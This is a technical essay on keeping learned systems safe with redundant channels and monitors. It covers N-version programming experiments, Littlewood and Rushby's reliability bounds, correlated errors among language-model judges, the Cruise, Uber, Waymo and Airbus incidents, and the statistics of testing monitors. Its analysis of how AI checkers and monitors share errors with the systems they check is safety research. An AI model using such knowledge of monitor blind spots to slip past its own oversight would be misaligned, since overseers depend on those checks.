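A checker that is almost always right could still fail on every input where the component it checks fails, as one pair of programs shows. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, was right on 99.9% of all inputs but failed on all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, we would expect them to fail together less than once.

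Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

### The dispute over the experiment

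Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had followed no common development standard, tested too little and worked on too small a problem. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that studies should count joint failures, where programs fail on the same input, rather than identical faults. A voter can give a wrong result when programs fail together, whatever the reason. In their own experiment, four programs shared a mistake about comparing angles, but it caused only eight joint failures. Other faults looked unrelated and still caused joint failures. The UCLA study had published no failure rates, so it couldn't show that programs failed independently. A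 NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's, tested for independence and also rejected it.

The critics were right that the experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson had said so themselves. But nobody in the dispute produced data that supported independence.

In the experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40, so voting made the system much more reliable. But a majority vote of three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed on only about one. A safety case based on independence would therefore have understated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

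### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They had 23 language models, run through five coding tools, each attempt the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

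Many programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

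Using different programming languages didn't eliminate shared errors. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Exact matches were also common between programs from different coding tools.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing the effect of one unusually bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three voters share. About a third of the possible trios still failed on some inputs.

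### Pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the independence assumption for some systems. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems, or channels, can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The other channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

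Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it never fails in the relevant way, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Their argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
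2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect on all demands alike. Its imperfection therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular one, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

Two fallible channels need an independence assumption because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely. Hard demands don't matter in Littlewood and Rushby's argument because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand where A fails.

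If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Testers can estimate p_A by running A on demands like those it will meet in operation, but p_B is a judgement about a particular design, based on its simplicity, proofs and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, though they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

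The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so A could be a neural network. B could be a verified switching rule with its fallback, if one could plausibly claim that they never fail. If B were instead a second neural network trained to check the first, nobody could plausibly make that claim, so the covariance would matter again.

### What the bound still assumes

A checker that has been proved to meet its specification can still fail, because the specification may omit a dangerous situation. The misunderstanding that caused the omission may also have affected the checked component. Shared sensors cause a similar problem, because both components can respond correctly to the same false reading.

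The assessor's uncertainty about p_A and p_B can also link the two channels. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the requirements, in which case p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. Otherwise p_A is 0.01 and p_B is 0.5. The averages are about 0.0011 and 0.051, and their product is about 0.00006. But the average of p_A × p_B is about 0.0005, about nine times as much, because both probabilities are higher if the developers misunderstood the requirements.

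Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability that something common to both channels makes the system fail. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which doubles the failure probability in the example to 1 in 50,000. If both channels improved until p_A and p_B were each 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. At that point, only better evidence about the requirements and the shared parts would help.

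The assessor has to judge whether C captures all the dependence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, treat the dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels as a remaining problem. The assessor can reach a weaker conclusion without assuming that these beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, can be at least 85% confident that their product is below 1 in 100 million. This is because the chance that at least one of the two beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, the sum of the 5% and 10% doubts, however the doubts are related.

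### False alarms

A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this separately, because a monitor that never misses a failure may still raise false alarms. For a monitor that watches another component, their bounds are:

- **Missed failures per hour:** M₁ + F_A × P₁, where F_A is the component's failure rate and P₁ is the probability that the monitor can miss a failure.
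- **False alarms per hour:** M₂ + F_B × P₂, where P₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise false alarms and F_B is how often it would do so in that case.

M₁ and M₂ are the contributions of shared parts, such as sensors.

Suppose M₁ and M₂ are negligible, the component fails once in 10,000 hours, and P₁ and P₂ are both 1 in 1,000. Missed failures then occur at most once in 10 million hours. If a faulty monitor would raise a false alarm every 1,000 hours, false alarms occur at most once in a million hours, a bound ten times higher. The component's reliability reduces missed failures but not false alarms. A monitor whose false alarms are dangerous therefore needs strong evidence that it will not raise them, as well as evidence that it will not miss failures.

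In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was specified to treat such readings as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset even though the readings were correct. The reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

In 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. It made the warning depend on the same mistaken assessment of the computers' health that had caused the problem. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among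 the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

When the checker and the checked component are both language models, neither is plausibly perfect, so the covariance between their errors matters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice answers and on a task that matched job applicants to vacancies. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

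| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These figures don't show how often both models err. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8, after adjusting for other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

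*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured how often models fail together. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates a panel's effective number of independent votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine models count as about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could equal more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

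Kohli's test used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models consistently interpret a sentence differently from most people. A checker with the same interpretation would still miss the difference.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On average they were right 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For two judges with these figures, the probability that both are wrong is 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 4.8%. So when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% across all cases.

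### Which kinds of diversity help

Using different developers seems to prevent shared faults less than people expected. Knight and Leveson found faults shared between programs from two universities, and Ron and colleagues found them across coding tools from different companies. Littlewood and Rushby mention a more encouraging case: Airbus flight controls use separately developed software and, after long service, had apparently had no critical failure where they used it. We can't tell from this record how much of the success came from diversity.

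**Different training** can matter, but nobody has isolated the effect of training data. The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured depend strongly on which models they paired:

| Pair of judges | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Copies of one small model, trained with different random seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Two leading models from Google | 0.40 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
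| A leading model and a smaller open-weight one | 0.07 |

The leading and smaller models differ in size, ability and training method as well as in data, so the low correlation in the last row could have several causes. The low correlation also didn't guarantee better decisions. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes on this test, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the smaller models made more mistakes of their own.

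Different algorithms don't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge, although it tested only two judges of that kind. Giving the checker a different task may help more. Sha's order check doesn't sort the list again, so it avoids the mistakes that a second sorting program might share with the first. Likewise, a monitor of fuel distribution does a different job from the software that pumps the fuel.

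*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) combined different models into a panel with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes to simulated cloud systems, while a single model approved 18.5%. Some panel members could veto a change on their own, so the improvement didn't come from diversity alone.

**Different sensors** have the clearest rationale, because a fault in one kind needn't affect the others. Nuclear protection systems often measure temperature, pressure and flow separately. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as common practice but don't measure how much it reduces joint failures. Such measurements would be hard to obtain for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence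 at the reliability these systems need. For example, aviation rules allow some failures only once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years.

Separate sensors help only if the system also keeps their readings separate until the check. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because a faulty algorithm let through false spikes in the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft's flight controls used diverse software, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

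## Whether the fallback action is safe

A monitor that catches every failure of a learned component helps only if the system can then do something safe. Every guarantee for a switching design therefore depends on having, in every state where the switch may occur, at least one available action that keeps the system safe from then on. The recoverable set is the set of states where such an action exists. If it is empty, even a perfect switching rule can't keep the system safe.

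The fallback also has to find the safe action with the information it has. Sensor readings usually fit several possible states, and the fallback must choose one action for all of them. Suppose a car's software detects a cyclist beside it but can't determine on which side. Moving right is safe only if the cyclist is on the left, and moving left is safe only if the cyclist is on the right, so the fallback can't be sure of choosing a safe move even though one exists.

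The usual fallback for a driverless car that can't continue its trip is a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that this term overstates how safe the stop is. The definition requires the stop to reduce the risk of a crash, but not to minimize it.

### A robotaxi that pulled over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her at 8.3 m/s. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, reconstructed what happened next (Cruise, 2024).

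| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian, but the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, based partly on where the impact had occurred. It inferred the location from the objects it had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was so close that the car hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, visible. The software concluded that the collision was on the side and chose the milder response, pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have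 stayed where it was, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it might be a pedestrian, but it did not apply the same caution to where the object was. Remaining stationary would have blocked a lane but would have been suitable after either a side or a frontal impact. Pulling over was acceptable only if nobody was under the car, and the software had no good grounds for assuming that. It had lost track of a pedestrian moments before the collision, and a side camera showed her legs throughout.

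The monitor that ended the dragging detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, but it had no information about a person either. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The monitor in RSimplex uses a similar check, comparing a vehicle's motion with its model.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed still.

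### Robotaxis in a power failure

Stopping and waiting for remote staff can also fail if many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

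In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said the failure developed slowly. Signals began to go dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for unrelated reasons such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

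People had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand, at least 63 times according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. The SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power failure.

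A backlog of requests to remote staff can appear suddenly. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars that share staff who can answer 40 requests a minute, where each car waits where it is until it gets an answer.

| Average driving time between a car's requests | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Cars waiting at any moment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27 | Few | Short |
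| 15 minutes | 53 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |

In the second row, cars keep stopping until only 600 are still driving, because 600 cars make 40 requests a minute. Doubling each car's request rate therefore takes the fleet from almost no waiting to a quarter of its cars being stopped in the road.

For a single car, stopping to ask remote staff was a reasonable fallback, because they usually answered promptly. Prompt answers depended on few cars asking at the same time, but a power failure makes many cars ask at once. If the system must guarantee that cars don't block the streets, its trusted core therefore includes the capacity of the remote staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

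Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. That is hard to organise if the system treats every car as independent. A proof that each car's fallback is safe on its own would not account for this blocking unless its model of the world included other cars using the same fallback.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens queues but also reduces the number of human checks. The filing doesn't report how often staff had told a car not to proceed, which would show how much safety those checks provided.

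### Emergency braking in the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system crashed in Tempe, Arizona. The final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the system handled emergencies.

Its radar first detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The sequence was then as follows:

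1. For one second, the system suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator in the driver's seat.
2. If the hazard remained after that second, the system calculated whether its maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision.
3. If so, it would brake that hard. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

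In Tempe, the permitted braking was no longer enough to prevent the collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 17 m/s (39 mph) and killed her.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The system defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Automatic braking was restricted to those same limits, so once the system had recognised an emergency, automatic braking could prevent a collision only if the system had misjudged the hazard or the hazard had since changed.

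The intended fallback was therefore the operator, who was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. Even an attentive operator would probably have been too late if the first sign of trouble had come 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. A reaction time of a tenth of a second would have used up the difference.

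Braking could still have reduced the harm. If the system had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 8 m/s. With the limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have been about 15.5 m/s, only slightly below the actual speed. When no action can prevent a collision, a fallback needs a second objective, such as minimizing impact speed, and Uber's system had none.

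A safe action was available earlier. Uber later ran a simulation in which newer software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time to prevent the crash.

### How false alarms weaken monitors

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 kilometres and its detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 kilometres. About 99% of its emergency stops are needless, and each one could cause a rear-end collision. Developers and passengers see these stops regularly but almost never see the crash the detector is meant to prevent, which creates steady pressure to make it less sensitive.

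Uber's car had a second emergency braking system, installed by Volvo. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), investigators found that Uber had disabled it whenever the computer was driving. According to the preliminary report, the car had no emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Without it, the trusted core included the operator's attention. The NTSB found that Uber had also removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road.

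After the crash, Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. It had also changed how the software tracked and predicted movement, so the result suggests that better detection can reduce false alarms without delaying the response to real ones. It doesn't show that the old software could have done without the delay.

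Similar pressure may have shaped Cruise's fallback. Koopman conjectures that intense criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic could have led its designers to prefer pulling over to staying put. Exponent's public analysis doesn't settle this, because Cruise redacted the passage on where its cars were allowed to pull over.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, shows that a fallback can be effective when a safe action is nearly always available. It prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or focus too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

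The system combines the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and a model of how the aircraft can manoeuvre. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

A simple calculation shows when that last moment comes. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ with a constant speed v, and pulls up at n times the acceleration of gravity g, the height it loses before levelling out is

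h = (v²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

At 200 m/s and 5 g, an aircraft loses about 134 metres of height pulling out of a 30° dive and 480 metres pulling out of a 60° dive. In the 30° dive, it loses another 100 metres for every second spent rolling the wings level. As with the car approaching an obstacle, the threshold depends on the model being right. An aircraft that can pull only 4 g would need about 178 metres for the same 30° dive, and an error in the map would reduce the margin directly.

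The developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because most flights never need a recovery, while a needless one could endanger any flight. Pilots who expect needless recoveries may also turn the system off.

Waiting until the last moment serves the second requirement, because a pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so by then. Auto GCAS waits, but it acts while the recovery would still work. Uber's one-second delay had a similar purpose, but it started when the braking the system was permitted to use was already insufficient.

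Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, the highest count published by its developers. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The saves are good evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works. In one case, the system began the recovery when a student pilot had lost consciousness and the aircraft was heading for the ground. But a count of saves can't show how often the system intervened needlessly.

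Much of this success comes from the fact that the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and the air above it is usually empty. Other aircraft make the problem harder because a climb that avoids the ground could lead into one of them. A companion system for preventing mid-air collisions performed well in flight tests in 2017, but it requires aircraft to share their positions. AFRL reported that it couldn't enter service because no suitable encrypted data link was available.

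## Safety monitors that are themselves learned

Auto GCAS can recognise danger with a terrain map and a model of the aircraft. A driverless car may have to recognise that a school bus is letting children off, and nobody can write a formula for how that looks in camera images. Some developers therefore train the monitor as well as the driving model. They can't prove such a monitor correct in general, so they have to justify trust in it with tests or proofs of narrower properties. Both kinds of evidence are less useful if the monitor tends to fail when the driving model does.

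### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a large driving model and a separate layer that checks its plans. Smaller models with a similar structure run in the cars. The process works roughly as follows:

1. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a set of learned features. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle.
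2. A component named the World Decoder uses both encoders' outputs to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate trajectories for the car. It also produces "signals for trajectory validation".
3. The validation layer checks the trajectories.

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and a "hard backstop", and says it checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer can be a hard backstop in the sense that the car never follows a trajectory the layer rejects. But the layer can still accept a dangerous trajectory, because a learned judgement can be wrong.

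Both posts present the layer as separate from the driving model, but only some of what it needs is clearly separate.

| What the layer needs | Separate from the driving model? |
|---|---|
| The decision to accept or reject a trajectory | Yes |
| Signals for validation | Not entirely, since the World Decoder produces some |
| Objects and road layout | Apparently not: Waymo credits the driving model's own objects and map with making validation possible |
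| Sensors, training data and computer | Waymo doesn't specify |

By Bansal and colleagues' definition, the encoders feed into both the trajectories and the validation signals. If the encoders miss a truck, the World Decoder may plan a path through it, and a layer that relies on the same list of objects would not detect the error. The layer is better suited to catching cases where the model detects the truck but still generates a path that hits it. This check is useful because a generative model can produce a bad path from accurate information.

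Neither post gives the layer's miss rate or false-alarm rate, or describes what the car does after a rejection. The Cruise crash showed that what the car does next can matter as much as the rejection itself.

### Two stacks, or one network

NVIDIA sells carmakers a system with two complete sets of driving software, or stacks. One is an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that turns camera images into driving actions. The other is a "safety-certified" stack with its own planning and its own perception, which NVIDIA calls "classical". The second stack may therefore detect an object that Alpamayo misses. NVIDIA describes more independence than Waymo does.

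How much protection the classical stack gives depends on which stack prevails when it and Alpamayo disagree, and NVIDIA doesn't say which does. If the classical stack can always veto, its false alarms will stop the car. If Alpamayo can overrule it, its output is only advisory. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo without describing them. It also reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD has certified the development processes. The certification is evidence of careful engineering, but it doesn't measure how often the stack misses a pedestrian.

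Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The best argument for leaving out a separate monitor is that judging a trajectory requires interpreting the scene. A monitor that does this less accurately than the driving network will reject good manoeuvres, and needless braking causes crashes. If the monitor is equally accurate, it is in effect a second driving network, probably trained on similar data and prone to similar mistakes. The developer might prevent more crashes by spending the same effort on the first network.

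Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determines what is relevant. But Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that pure end-to-end systems don't meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. He gave no figures, and Axios points out that a high standard favours the company with the longest record.

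The disagreement is partly about whether a monitor can be useful if it interprets the scene much less fully than the driving system does. It can for solid obstacles, since Perception Simplex brakes for a stationary truck without identifying it as a truck. The case for a single network is stronger for hazards that depend on what an object means. The lane next to a school bus may be empty, but only a system that can interpret the bus's stop arm can tell that the car must not use it.

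### Cars that passed school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a new software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. While yielding to a bus, a car could wrongly infer that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

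Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 cars to prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The inquiry does not establish that the update failed, since most incidents could fall after it simply because that period was longer. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations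 since March.

At least one later case had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

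None of these documents mentions the validation layer. A layer that checks compliance with traffic laws, as Waymo described it in August 2026, should have rejected these trajectories. If it was already in use in that form, it could have failed in three places.

| Possible failure | Evidence in the documents | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Its rules allowed the car to go | The update changed which of two rules took priority | Whether the layer used those rules or only the planner did |
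| Its inputs were wrong | The recall report blames a prediction, and in Austin a person gave a wrong answer | Whether the layer received the same prediction or answer |
| It misjudged correct inputs | None | A record of the layer's decisions |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions in each incident and to identify the failure mechanisms. Full answers would probably show which row applies. The recall report and the NTSB's account don't, so these incidents can't be counted as failures of the monitor itself. They are still evidence against the whole system, in which the monitor was meant to be the final safeguard.

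### Cars that entered construction zones

Another recall, of 3,871 cars, involved the same gap. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

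The "and/or" leaves open whether a monitor could have helped. If the software recognised the zone but gave it too low a priority, a separate layer with a firm rule against entering closed lanes could have stopped the car. A layer that relied on the same perception couldn't have applied that rule if the software didn't recognise the zone. Checking physical limits wouldn't have helped then either, because a closed lane can be smooth and empty. The report doesn't mention the layer here either.

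Waymo first restricted freeway driving, a crude safeguard that works even if no model recognises any cones. The later update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a monitor fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p if a monitor that failed at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

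(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), where ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. A failure rate of 1 in 100 requires 299 trials, and a rate of one in a million requires about three million. If the monitor fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, and after two failures to 6.3/p.

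Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If some type of accident had never happened in 200 million miles, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 67 million miles with 95% confidence. That bound would describe the whole car, but the monitor is tested only when the driving model proposes something dangerous, so a better driving model gives the monitor fewer tests. If the model makes one dangerous proposal every 100,000 miles, 200 million miles contain 2,000 tests, and a perfect record supports a miss rate below 1 in 667. If the model becomes ten times safer, the same distance contains 200 tests, and a perfect record supports only a miss rate below 1 in 67.

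The trials also have to resemble actual use, and Waymo's recalls illustrate several ways in which they may not.

Waymo's cars already had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, but the fault with school buses appeared only with a new software release, so clean encounters with earlier versions were no evidence about the new one. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would need 50 weeks to cover 200 million miles with a single version.

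Failures cluster, so seven cars with the same software that meet similar cones on the same day don't provide seven independent trials. Successes cluster too, so a million passes through one easy junction count for much less than a million independent trials.

Situations that are rare in testing can be common in deployment. Suppose one test trial in 10,000 involves a school bus. Three million trials without a failure then include about 300 with buses, which is only enough to support a failure rate around buses below about 1 in 100. On a school route where one trial in 100 involves a bus, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the 1 in a million that the test seemed to support.

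Simulation can supply many rare situations, and Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles. But its simulator, its driving model and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving all come from the same foundation model. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework", and a shared model carries some of the same risk. If the foundation model represents cones poorly, the simulator may generate unrealistic construction zones and the Critic may fail to detect when a car enters one. Evidence from outside the model is therefore especially valuable. Waymo collects feedback from passengers and the public, and it found the first school-bus error by monitoring cars on the road.

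### What verifiers can prove about networks

A proof covers every input in a set, so it doesn't need three million trials. The standard example is a group of 45 small networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its inputs are five numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft, and it scores five possible pieces of advice, such as turning left. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

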